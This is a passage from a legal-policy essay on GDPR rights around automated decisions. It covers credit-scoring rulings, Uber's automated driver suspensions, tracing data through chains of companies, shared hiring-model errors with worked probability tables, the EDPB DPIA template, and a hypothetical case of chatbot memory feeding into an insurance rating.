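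The CJEU said that a national court could, for example, accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have changed the result. An agency might write: "We used your age, your address and two payment records. An unpaid bill from 2021 lowered your score the most. Without it, you would have scored 58 instead of 41." Most people can understand this, and someone who had paid the bill would know what to dispute.

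Such an answer can still leave a lot out, because many different changes might have raised the score and the agency chooses which to mention. It could mention the unpaid bill and omit a postcode that lowered the score nearly as much. A month after the judgment, Langenbucher and Bauer (2025), in *Explaining credit scores*, asked whether the judgment would make scoring more transparent. That probably depends on whether courts let agencies give only a single convenient comparison.

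The agency had to explain the difference between the good result CK received and the bad one behind the refusal, because that difference was part of the "logic involved". Under the general right of access to her data, she could also check the data that went into the profile the agency made for the phone operator, and demand a copy of the profile if the agency had not shown it to her.

### Who checks a trade secret

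The expert's list contained other people's scores and material that an agency would probably want to keep confidential. Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act generally excluded access if it would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy.

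A controller that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the supervisory authority or the court. The authority or court weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see, but she should not be left with nothing. The same procedure applies to other people's data, including the comparison scores that the Vienna expert wanted.

This only partly meets the Vienna judges' concern about false answers. CK has no general right to verify the explanation herself, although a judge who sees the formula can check it for her. That takes time and expertise, and the Vienna court had needed an outside expert just to say what information was necessary. The procedure covers what the agency would have to disclose about its own profiling, and would not by itself show CK what the phone operator did with the profile or what other information the operator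 used.

### An order with a four-week deadline

On 28 May 2025, three months after the CJEU's judgment, Austria's Bundesverwaltungsgericht applied it in another man's case against a credit agency (PPC Land, *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*). The man had complained in December 2018, after receiving a three-page answer to his access request.

The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024) records the agency's defence from earlier in the proceedings. The agency denied making automated decisions under Article 22 and argued that a choice about which payment methods to offer the man could not have harmed him significantly. It also said it currently held no score for him, though it had supplied a rating of 2.02 in the past.

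The agency did outline its method. Income, payment behaviour and line of business counted most. People without payment problems scored between 1 and 3, where lower was better, and socio-demographic data determined their place within that range. For example, the agency assumed that young people had a higher risk of default. It regarded further details of the weighting as a trade secret.

The court gave the agency four weeks to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. The court rejected the agency's claim of secrecy because, despite repeated requests, the agency had not shown which information was secret or submitted it for the court to weigh. The man's scores, which came to light only during the proceedings, indicated very good creditworthiness.

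The court also found that the agency had described its purposes too vaguely. It had told the man that it processed his data to provide credit and marketing information, without saying which data served which purpose. Some of the data came from address publishers, and Austrian trade law allows companies to use such data only for marketing. Without a breakdown, he could not check whether the agency had used marketing data in his credit score. This part of the ruling is useful wherever organisations share data, because the data often come with limits on their use that a later recipient could ignore.

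The part about scoring logic may be less secure now. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof required a link between a score and a specific decision about the person, and it is not clear which decision this man's good scores had led to. Someone in his position today might obtain an explanation of the purposes but not of the scoring logic. He waited more than six years for the order, partly because the Datenschutzbehörde missed its six-month deadline for deciding his complaint.

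### Uber's drivers

Uber assessed its drivers itself, without an outside company. It collected their trip data and customer ratings, ran the software that evaluated both, and blocked drivers' accounts.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), found that Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts without human involvement between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings. The software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it flagged suspected fraud. Low customer ratings could also lead to a temporary block, or to a permanent one if they persisted. The AP found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 and had given drivers less information about the automated decisions than Article 13 requires.

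The fraud system checked for patterns such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare, or trips that a driver accepted without intending to complete (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). According to the same article, Uber called the fine disproportionate, said that its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, and described the fraud suspensions as usually brief.

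Whether a brief suspension affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply is legally debatable. The Article 29 Working Party considers how long an effect lasts, which helps Uber, but also how far the decision affects someone's circumstances. A driver who depends on Uber loses income from the first hour. CNIL, the French supervisory authority, says in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) that blocked drivers could no longer make rides or earn money. The argument that the effect was significant seems stronger, at least for drivers who had no other platform to switch to that day.

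Reports differ on what Uber says about permanent deactivations. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, Uber says it has never automated one. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reports Uber as saying that it no longer makes permanent deactivations through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. To decide whether these deactivations were automated, the courts will have to look at what Uber's reviewers did.

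Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, saying that 126 in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. This figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The AP has not published a total. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover of roughly 44.5 billion euros, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

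The case began when 171 French drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the CNIL in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads a cross-border case. Uber's is in the Netherlands, so the complaint moved there. Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* dates the start of the Dutch investigation to April 2021.

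Access requests helped to start the Uber case. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group, had supported French drivers who wanted data about the algorithmic decisions affecting their work. Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations* describes an earlier fine, imposed in December 2023, partly because Uber had made it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to access their data. The same set of complaints led to a fine of 290 million euros in July 2024 for transferring drivers' data to the United States.

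The AP signed its decision on automated deactivation on 17 August 2026, eight years after the earliest incidents, four years after the latest and about six years after the complaint. According to the AP, Uber has stopped the practice. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final judgment. The fine does not compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

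These delays arose even though the AP had only one corporate group to investigate. Uber could not claim that someone else had calculated the rating or blocked the driver. If one separate company had scored the drivers and another had verified their identities, the AP would have had to establish each company's role before determining who had made each decision.

### Following the data to another organisation

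If the reason for a decision lies with another organisation, the person first has to find that organisation. She can ask a controller who it gave her data to (Article 15(1)(c)) and where it got the data (Article 15(1)(g)).

The right to know the recipients is the stronger of the two because of the Court of Justice's ruling of 12 January 2023 in *RW v Österreichische Post* (case C-154/21). RW had asked Austria's postal company who had received RW's data. The company answered that it offered data to business customers for marketing. During the court case it added that these customers included mail-order firms, IT companies, charities and political parties, but it named none of them.

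The CJEU held that a controller must give the actual identity of the recipients if the person asks for it, unless it cannot identify them or can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The lower Austrian courts had read the phrase "the recipients or categories of recipient" in Article 15(1)(c) as letting the company choose which to disclose. The CJEU reasoned that people need the names to use their other rights, such as asking a recipient to delete their data.

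The right to know the source covers only "any available information". An agency that merged several databases and did not record where each entry came from can therefore give an incomplete answer without necessarily breaking Article 15. The processing records that Article 30 requires must list categories of recipients but need not mention sources. This disadvantages someone who has been refused a contract, because she usually has to start with the organisation that refused her and trace the data back to its source.

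The Austrian complaint against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier shows how tracing can fail. According to noyb, nobody told the customer about the score or the supplier's automated refusal. The Datenschutzbehörde found that KSV1870 had violated his rights to learn where his data came from, who received it and the logic behind his score. It also found that the agency had breached Article 14, which required it to tell him about the automated decision without being asked.

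PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* reports that the authority imposed disclosure duties on both the supplier and the agency. However, each company had to explain only its own decision. The authority ruled 13 months after the complaint, faster than in CK's case.

Article 14 should make much of this tracing unnecessary, because it requires each controller to name its source without being asked. But Article 14(5) exempts controllers when informing the person would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the purpose of the processing. A fraud-detection company might claim the last exemption because a warning could help fraudsters. Article 14(5) also exempts data that a law expressly requires the controller to obtain or disclose, provided that law protects the person's interests, and data covered by a legal duty of professional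 secrecy.

None of the exceptions in Article 14(5) applies to a request under Article 15. A fraud-detection company that lawfully did not notify someone may still have to answer if that person requests access, although Article 23 also lets national law restrict the right of access. But people can only send a request to a company they know exists. If several companies in a chain rely on Article 14(5), the only way to discover them may be to ask one after another.

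### Four requests in a row

Suppose Clara applies for a phone contract and the operator's software refuses her. The operator bought a credit score from an agency. The agency used an entry from a payment database that another company runs, and that company got the entry from an online shop. Clara has never heard of the agency or the database. The operator, the agency, the database company and the shop are separate controllers.

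Under Article 12(3), each controller has one month to answer, or three if the requests are complex or numerous. To extend the deadline, it must tell the requester and give reasons within the first month. Clara sends her first request on 1 March and each further request on the day she receives the previous answer.

| Controller | What Clara learns | Latest answer without extensions | Latest answer if all four extend |
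|---|---|---|---|
| Phone operator | Her score was 47, the minimum was 50, and the score came from the agency | 1 April | 1 June |
| Credit agency | An unpaid invoice cost her 10 points; the entry came from the payment database | 1 May | 1 September |
| Payment database | The online shop reported the invoice | 1 June | 1 December |
| Online shop | The invoice belonged to another customer with a similar name | 1 July | 1 March of the next year |

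So it can take four months to find the error even if every company meets the normal deadline, and twelve if each extends it. Extensions should be rare, because a question about the source of one entry is hardly complex. But the timings in the table hold only if Clara loses no time between requests, nobody asks her for further proof of identity, and all four companies know their sources and answer properly. If even one refused, she might have to complain to a supervisory authority. The European Commission has also proposed making it easier for controllers to refuse access requests.

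Clara could save time by asking several companies at once. The operator's privacy notice might name the agency, and in a country with only a few large agencies she could write to all of them on the first day. She would still be unlikely to guess the shop. Delay can also mean she loses evidence, because scores change and companies delete data. In the Austrian case of May 2025, the agency said it no longer held a score for the complainant.

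Once she finds the error, correcting it should be easier. She can require the shop to correct the entry under Article 16, and the shop must inform the database under Article 19. The database must then correct its own entry and inform the agency.

### Four correct answers and another refusal

The agency's answer gives Clara good reason to expect that this will solve her problem. Without the invoice, she would have had 57 points on 1 March, above the operator's minimum of 50. The CJEU suggested this kind of comparison in CK's case.

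But suppose the operator also reports refused applications to the payment database, and the agency deducts eight points for a recent refusal. After the first refusal, Clara's score falls from 47 to 39. When the agency removes the invoice, her score rises ten points to 49. She applies again, and the operator refuses her because she is one point short.

The agency correctly explained to Clara the score it had calculated on 1 March, and the operator correctly explained its minimum. The record of the first refusal is also accurate, so she cannot have it rectified, even though the refusal would not have happened without the shop's mistake. She could object to its use or demand its erasure on other grounds, but first she would have to notice that the refusal had lowered her score. A new request to the agency might reveal the deduction, though the answer could take up to three months. It might not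 reveal that the agency's own faulty score had caused the refusal, because the agency may not know why the operator turned her down.

A court could use the wording of Article 15(1)(h) here, because it requires a controller to explain the "significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for the person, as well as the logic. An agency that knows its customers report refusals, and that deducts points for them, could arguably have to warn Clara that one low score may lead to the next. The Court of Justice did not interpret this phrase in CK's case because the Vienna court had not asked about it. Even a generous reading would cover only the consequences that the agency envisages. If the operator reported refusals to a database that the agency used without knowing what the entries meant, neither company could give the warning.

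## Hiring systems that reject the same person everywhere

In Clara's case, the companies harmed her by passing data to one another. Organisations can also shut someone out without exchanging any data, if their systems make the same mistakes. This is a particular risk in hiring, because many employers buy screening software from the same few vendors or use similar language models. Each employer's error rate may be acceptable on its own. But the harm to someone they all reject is a cumulative effect, meaning it comes from several organisations' combined processing and is greater than any one organisation's assessment shows.

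### Five employers with the same error rate

Suppose suitable applicants each apply to the same five employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, meaning that rejection by one employer does not make rejection by another more likely, the probability that all five reject a given applicant is 0.1 to the power 5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model in the same way, they reject the same people, and the probability is 1 in 10. With *k* employers and a wrongful rejection rate of *p*, the probability is *p* to the power *k* if the errors are independent and *p* if they are fully shared.

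Real systems probably fall in between. For example, half of each employer's wrongful rejections might come from a weakness that all five systems share, such as misreading foreign qualifications, while the other half are independent.

| Out of 100,000 suitable applicants | Independent errors | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly rejected by any given employer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
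| Wrongly rejected by at least one employer | 40,951 | about 27,500 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly rejected by all five | 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |

Each employer can measure only the first row, so all five DPIAs report the same 10 per cent in every scenario. The total number of wrongful rejections also stays at 50,000. When employers share the same errors, these rejections fall on fewer people, who are then rejected everywhere. Adding a sixth employer would cut the risk of total exclusion by a factor of ten if errors were independent, but would make no difference if it used the same model as the others.

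Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, argue that errors are worse when they fall on the same people, because getting one acceptance instead of none usually matters much more than getting two instead of one. This seems right for jobs, since most people can take only one.

### Early research on shared algorithms

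In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied what happens when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, which they call algorithmic monoculture. In their mathematical model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly general conditions, both firms can rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if both used human evaluators.

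This is possible because, when both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second takes the runner-up from the same ranking, which may contain errors. Its own evaluators would judge the remaining candidates independently. In this model, the loss falls on the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention applicants being locked out of the market as a separate concern, but do not measure it.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a measure for that concern, which it calls outcome homogenisation. The measure divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A result of 1 means that every system fails the same person no more often than chance would predict. For the five employers with fully shared errors, the result is 10,000.

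Researchers have tested whether systems built from shared components fail the same people, an effect called homogenisation. On three datasets commonly used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on how the models were adapted. Employers that build on the same foundation model may therefore reject the same people, but will not necessarily do so.

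Toups and colleagues studied commercial systems that recognised spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text, comparing three companies' systems on each of eleven datasets. On one dataset of spoken digits, the three systems had error rates of 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have got 2.7 per cent of the recordings wrong, but they all got 12.9 per cent wrong. Joint failures were more common than independent errors would predict on all eleven datasets.

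Improving one system did little to reduce the failures shared by all three. On average, only about 10 per cent of a system's improvement was on cases that the other two also got wrong, though these made up 27 per cent of what it could have improved. A company could therefore report falling error rates for years while the people whom every system fails see little benefit.

None of this data came from hiring, and the independence baseline does not account for some cases being harder than others. People also make the same mistakes as one another. When Toups and colleagues compared diagnoses from skin images, the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models' results. Replacing software with human recruiters would not necessarily make errors independent.

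### Language models that agree when they are wrong

An employer that uses a different language model from its competitors may still reject the same applicants. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, models will have a larger proportion of their errors in common as they become more accurate.

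The same researchers had 20 language models rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. The simulation does not show how many of these exclusions were wrongful, because some applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job.

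Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. Each model chose between two synthetic applicants for a job, across 76 occupations. They varied one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant more than half the time.

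Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of this increase came from models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But the models also came to share a bias against older applicants, and they excluded 20.1 per cent of over-40s compared with 14.5 per cent of under-40s. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent.

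The age gap is better evidence of wrongful exclusion than the overall rate. The models had to reject one of two applicants each time, so all ten could correctly reject the same person if the other applicant was stronger. Differences in strength cannot explain the age gap, because the researchers gave the same applicant different ages. However, the applicants were synthetic, each faced only one rival, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the study does not measure how often real employers' systems exclude real people.

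### Four million applications to one vendor

The best evidence from actual hiring comes from pymetrics, a vendor that screens job applicants using online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish current employees in the role from random people in its database, then used the model to choose which applicants to recommend. The researchers count a missing recommendation as a rejection, because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to look at those who weren't recommended.

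Of the people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected for all four. Independent decisions would have produced about 3 per cent, based on a rough calculation from the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were recommended for none, which the researchers also found to be more than chance would produce. The figure for ten positions is more striking, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so it represents about 21 people. The figure for four positions is based on more than 35,000 people.

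Some of the overlap arose because different companies occasionally used the same model, which guaranteed the same result. More often the models differed, but pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who played badly on one morning could have those results count in every application they made during that time.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant was acceptable to at least 52 models, but people don't apply to 495 jobs. When the simulation restricted applicants to jobs that similar applicants had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent.

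Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not tell how many of the rejections were wrongful. To show that the overlap is specific to centralised screening, they compared it with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Those rejections closely matched the independence baseline. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment's designers made the CVs equally appealing. Real applicants differ much more in quality, which gives employers more reason to reject the same people.

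Combined figures can also hide problems in individual positions. Across all its clients, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants. That gap would not normally prompt an investigation under the US rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at four-fifths of the highest group's selection rate. But in 10.6 per cent of the positions with enough data, there was a significant gap beyond that limit for Black applicants. A regulator would therefore need each employer's results as well as the combined results.

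### Would different systems help anyone?

If there are only 30 jobs, 30 people get them whatever software the employers use. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore concentrates on who ultimately gets a job rather than who passes the first screening. It also points out that people shut out by a shared system have a strong complaint only if a feasible alternative would reduce exclusion instead of moving it to someone else.

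Kim and colleagues found some support for this view by simulating a market with 60 applicants and 30 employers, each with one vacancy. When all employers used the same language model, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked more, because the top candidates received several offers and could choose. The shared model also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made a match about twice as likely, compared with seven times as likely when employers ranked applicants at random.

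The objection is persuasive about how many people are left without a job, but less so about who they are. An applicant whom every system underrates for the same bad reason may be rejected again next year, whereas independent errors would at least fall on different people. The objection also depends on a fixed number of places. A lender or phone company can usually accept one more customer without refusing another, so in those markets shared errors can increase the number of people who go without.

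### One employer fills in the EDPB's form

On 10 March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft standard form for DPIAs, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), for public consultation, which closed on 9 June. According to the EDPB, national authorities are to adopt the final form as their only template or as a common basis for their own. Controllers do not have to use it and may choose their own method of analysing risk, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency*. That could change under pending proposals for the European Commission to adopt a common template and methodology, described in the law firm Matheson's note *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*.

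Suppose one of the five employers, a logistics company, honestly completes each field of the form for its screening software. The vendor is its processor, and the vendor's hosting company and model supplier are sub-processors.

| Part of the form | What the company writes | Could the other four employers appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Our own recruitment. We have left out other employers because we do not control them." | Only if the company chooses to include them |
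| Context | "Applicants for warehouse jobs, some of them long-term unemployed" | Yes, but the official examples do not mention them |
| Processing chain | Itself, the vendor, the hosting company and the model supplier | No, because they are separate controllers |
| Risks of the system as designed | "The software rejects some suitable applicants" | Yes, as a source of risk |
| Likelihood and severity | "10 per cent; moderate, because applicants can apply elsewhere" | Yes, because the severity depends on them |

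The company sets the boundaries of its own assessment. According to the guidance notes, the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026), the company must state what it has left out and why. Its reason for leaving out other employers is accurate. The notes also call for a description of the "full chain", but define this as the controller, processors and sub-processors.

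Unlike the Article 29 Working Party's checklist, the form has a separate section for risks that exist "even if everything works exactly as designed". A shared model that consistently rejects the same suitable people belongs there, because the harm involves no malfunction or security breach.

The most important entry is probably the severity rating. The notes describe risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, and the company has rated the severity as moderate because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. Whether that helps the applicant depends on other employers' systems. If errors are independent, 1 in 10,000 of the people this company wrongly rejects will also be rejected by all four other employers. If those employers use the same model as this company, all of them will be. The company's 10 per cent error rate is correct in both cases, but its reason for rating the harm as moderate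 holds only if errors are independent.

The form also has a box for reviewing an existing assessment because its "organisational or societal context" has changed. If competitors adopted the same software a year later, the company could tick this box, but it would first have to find out that they had.

### Does Article 35 cover other employers' systems?

Article 35 requires a controller to assess the impact of "the envisaged processing operations", which most naturally means the controller's own operations, since it can hardly justify a competitor's software or reduce its risks. The GDPR also lacks the broader wording that EU legislators have used elsewhere. The Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to manage "systemic risks", as the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) note. Environmental law expressly requires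 developers to assess cumulative effects.

The Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks covers a platform's own services and does not require one platform to assess another, so the comparison is of limited help. It is relevant mainly because it shows that legislators can write a duty that goes beyond harm to individual users.

Other wording in the GDPR could support the broader reading. Article 35(1) refers to the "context" of the processing, and under recital 90 the controller should consider the sources of the risk when assessing its likelihood and severity. The EDPB's notes go further and call for considering "all possible risk sources". On this reading, a diligent employer must consider that other employers will assess its applicants with the same model, just as a factory owner would consider whether the river the factory discharges into was already polluted.

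The two readings can be reconciled in a way that fits the text well. The company has to assess how its own rejection will affect an applicant, which depends on the labour market in which she is looking for work. If it knows that most local employers use the same vendor, it cannot properly write that applicants can simply apply elsewhere. It does not have to examine anyone else's system or assess whether its competitors' processing is necessary, proportionate or lawful.

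It leaves open how much the company has to find out. The EDPB's notes give examples of context, including the controller's relationship with data subjects, vulnerable groups and international transfers, but not other controllers' use of similar systems. A company that follows the examples could reasonably believe it has completed the field. The board could remove much of the doubt by adding one question to the final form about whether the people concerned are likely to face the same or a similar system elsewhere.

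### What the employer would need to know

Even an employer that accepts the broader reading would struggle to calculate the cumulative effect. It would need four kinds of information:

- where else its applicants apply;
- which models and thresholds those employers use;
- whether the same people are rejected there;
- how many of those people were suitable.

Applicants know where else they have applied, and each employer knows its own software. A vendor can link one person's results across its own customers, as pymetrics did with unique applicant numbers, but not across other vendors' customers. Nobody reliably knows how many rejected applicants were suitable, because they never got to do the job.

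The company has little power to obtain any of this. Its vendor has to help with the DPIA, but holds the other employers' data on their instructions and cannot simply share that data. The GDPR gives the company no right to information from its competitors. The five employers would need a legal basis to exchange lists of rejected applicants voluntarily, and the lists could easily become a blacklist, worsening the harm they were meant to measure.

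Applicants can ask each employer for their data under Article 15, and a trade union could collect the answers from many people, much as organisations supported Uber's drivers. This might reveal that the same people are rejected everywhere, but it would need many volunteers and would overrepresent people who suspect something went wrong.

A supervisory authority has the strongest powers, since Article 58 lets it order controllers and processors to provide any information it needs for its tasks, including personal data. It could require a vendor to supply linked results for all its customers and calculate how many people were rejected by every employer. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that US agencies explore using their investigative powers in a similar way. Bone and colleagues also think individual firms can hardly identify the problem, and want regulators to run standard audits that measure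 how closely different firms' biases match.

But the supervisory authority needs a reason to investigate, and five impact assessments that each report a moderate risk would not trigger prior consultation. Even if the authority read all five, it could not tell whether the errors affected the same people.

A vendor acting as a processor has no duty to write a DPIA, but if it decides for itself to reuse an applicant's results for other employers, it is probably a controller for that reuse. The SCHUFA ruling might also make it responsible for decisions where employers draw strongly on its scores. The vendor's own DPIA would then have to cover applicants across all its customers, and the vendor would already have the data to count total rejections. This would help where one vendor dominates, but not where five vendors sell different products that share the errors of similar language models. The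 employers could also carry out a shared assessment, if they can agree on one.

### What one employer can do alone

An employer can reduce the cumulative effect without knowing anything about the other employers. Suppose all five use the same model, and each wants to halve its wrongful rejections from 10 to 5 per cent. They could all install an improved version of the model that makes half as many errors, or each could keep the old model and have its own staff re-examine every rejected application and catch half of the mistakes.

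| Measure taken by all five employers | Wrongful rejections at each employer | Suitable applicants rejected by all five, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 per cent | 10,000 |
| Improved shared model | 5 per cent | 5,000 |
| Separate human review | 5 per cent | about 310 |

Separate reviews and an improved model look identical in each employer's DPIA, but separate reviews leave far fewer people rejected by all five employers. With separate reviews, each of the 10,000 people whom the model wrongly rejects has five chances to have the decision overturned, and only about 3 per cent of them, or roughly 300 people, fail every time. The improved model still wrongly rejects 5,000 people, who have no second chance at any employer. An employer that considers only its own error rate would probably choose the improved model because it is cheaper.

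The calculation assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. That is optimistic, since recruiters share prejudices and some applications are hard for anyone to judge. The benefit would also shrink if reviewers saw the software's recommendation first and tended to follow it, because all five would then repeat the model's mistakes.

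## A chatbot, an insurer and a harm that neither assessment shows

In the hiring example, each employer could at least measure its own error rate. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case in *Beyond Disclosure*, in which someone who reviewed each company's system separately would find nothing wrong. They call the harm compositional because it appears only when the steps are combined.

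The case is hypothetical. KC and colleagues make a legal argument and report no measurements, so their paper does not show how often such harm occurs.

### From a private worry to a risk rating

A cancer survivor, whom the paper calls X, lives in a country where the law lets her keep her past diagnosis from an insurer. Three things then happen:

1. X tells a chatbot that she is afraid the cancer will return. She has switched on its memory feature, so it saves what she says for later conversations.
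2. Later she asks the same chatbot to help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. X submits the answers.
3. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, assesses the application and rates X as higher-risk.

The two companies never exchange any data. Everything the insurer learns comes from X.

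Laws like the one protecting X exist because life and funeral insurers ask people about cancer long after they have recovered (Petrie-Flom Center, 2023). Cancerworld's *The Right to Be Forgotten* lists ten EU countries with binding protection. In Italy, people need not tell an insurer about a cancer if active treatment ended more than ten years ago without recurrence, or five years ago if they fell ill before 21, according to elipsLife's *Cancer-related Right to Be Forgotten*. An EU directive that has applied since 20 November 2026 covers insurance linked to consumer credit. It bars the use of cancer diagnoses after a period that each country sets, up to 15 years from the end of treatment, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits*.

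### Three conditions

KC and colleagues define a compositional privacy harm by three conditions:

- each step is lawful in itself;
- each step is necessary, so the information would not have reached the point of harm if any one of them had been missing or different;
- the outcome breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information, or a legal rule that protects it, and has a real effect on her.

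The first two conditions apply to X's case as follows.

| Step | Why it seems lawful | What would have prevented the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot saves the conversation | X switched the memory on | No saved notes |
| The chatbot drafts the answers | The operator's declared purpose is "personalised assistance" | Using only notes from similar situations |
| The software rates X | It uses only what X submitted | Ignoring the hints |

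The case meets the third condition because information that X shared for emotional support influences an insurance decision, although the law was supposed to keep her diagnosis out of such decisions.

KC and colleagues distinguish this from cumulative risk, where each step adds some risk that a reviewer of that step could notice and correct. The five employers are an example of cumulative risk. In a compositional case, a reviewer of any single step would correctly find it harmless. They compare this to gossip in which someone confides in a friend, the friend mentions it at dinner, and another guest repeats it to the first person's employer.

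The distinction matters because the usual remedies may not work. Reducing errors would help the rejected job applicants, but more accurate underwriting software might only detect X's hints more reliably.

KC and colleagues also exclude cases in which one company combines data from its own services, because data protection law already covers these. In the hard cases, no single company ever holds all the data.

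### Why the setting matters

The third condition comes from contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. On this theory, privacy means that information flows in ways that suit the setting, rather than secrecy or control over information. Whether a flow is suitable depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness in confidence keeps her privacy, but she loses it if the doctor gives the same information to her employer.

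In X's case, the information is always about her, but the recipient and the terms change. She confided in a chatbot to get support, and the information ended up with a company deciding how risky she was to insure. Contextual integrity can therefore explain what went wrong even though nobody hacked an account or named the diagnosis.

The theory works best where norms are settled, but people have had little time to develop norms for chatbots, which they may use as a confidant and an office assistant on the same day. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an experiment in which 300 ChatGPT users judged whether described uses of information were appropriate. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. The experiment does not establish what X could expect of her chatbot. The argument is stronger when it relies on the insurance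 law, under which her diagnosis should not count, whatever people think about chatbots.

### What each company would assess

According to KC and colleagues, the chatbot operator's DPIA would examine whether the notes in the memory store stay confidential and whether anyone could break in. Nobody broke in, so the assessment would have been correct.

A broader DPIA would also cover what the chatbot does with the notes, but that is hard to describe in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that DPIAs assume a fairly stable set of operations, whereas it is hard to specify beforehand which data AI agents will process and for what purposes. A general chatbot might use the same note in a recipe, a letter to a landlord or an insurance form.

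The insurer would probably need a DPIA too, because its software systematically evaluates people. KC and colleagues concentrate on the insurer's fundamental rights impact assessment, which the EU's AI Act requires for certain high-risk systems. They expect the insurer to ask whether the software is accurate and unbiased, given what applicants write, but not how applicants came to write it. X's answers were true, so the software had accurate data.

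A joint assessment would be the obvious way to connect the two, but KC and colleagues hold that the companies are not joint controllers because they share no common purpose. One helps a user to write, and the other prices risk. They may not even know they share a customer. They could be joint controllers if the insurer built the chatbot into its own application form.

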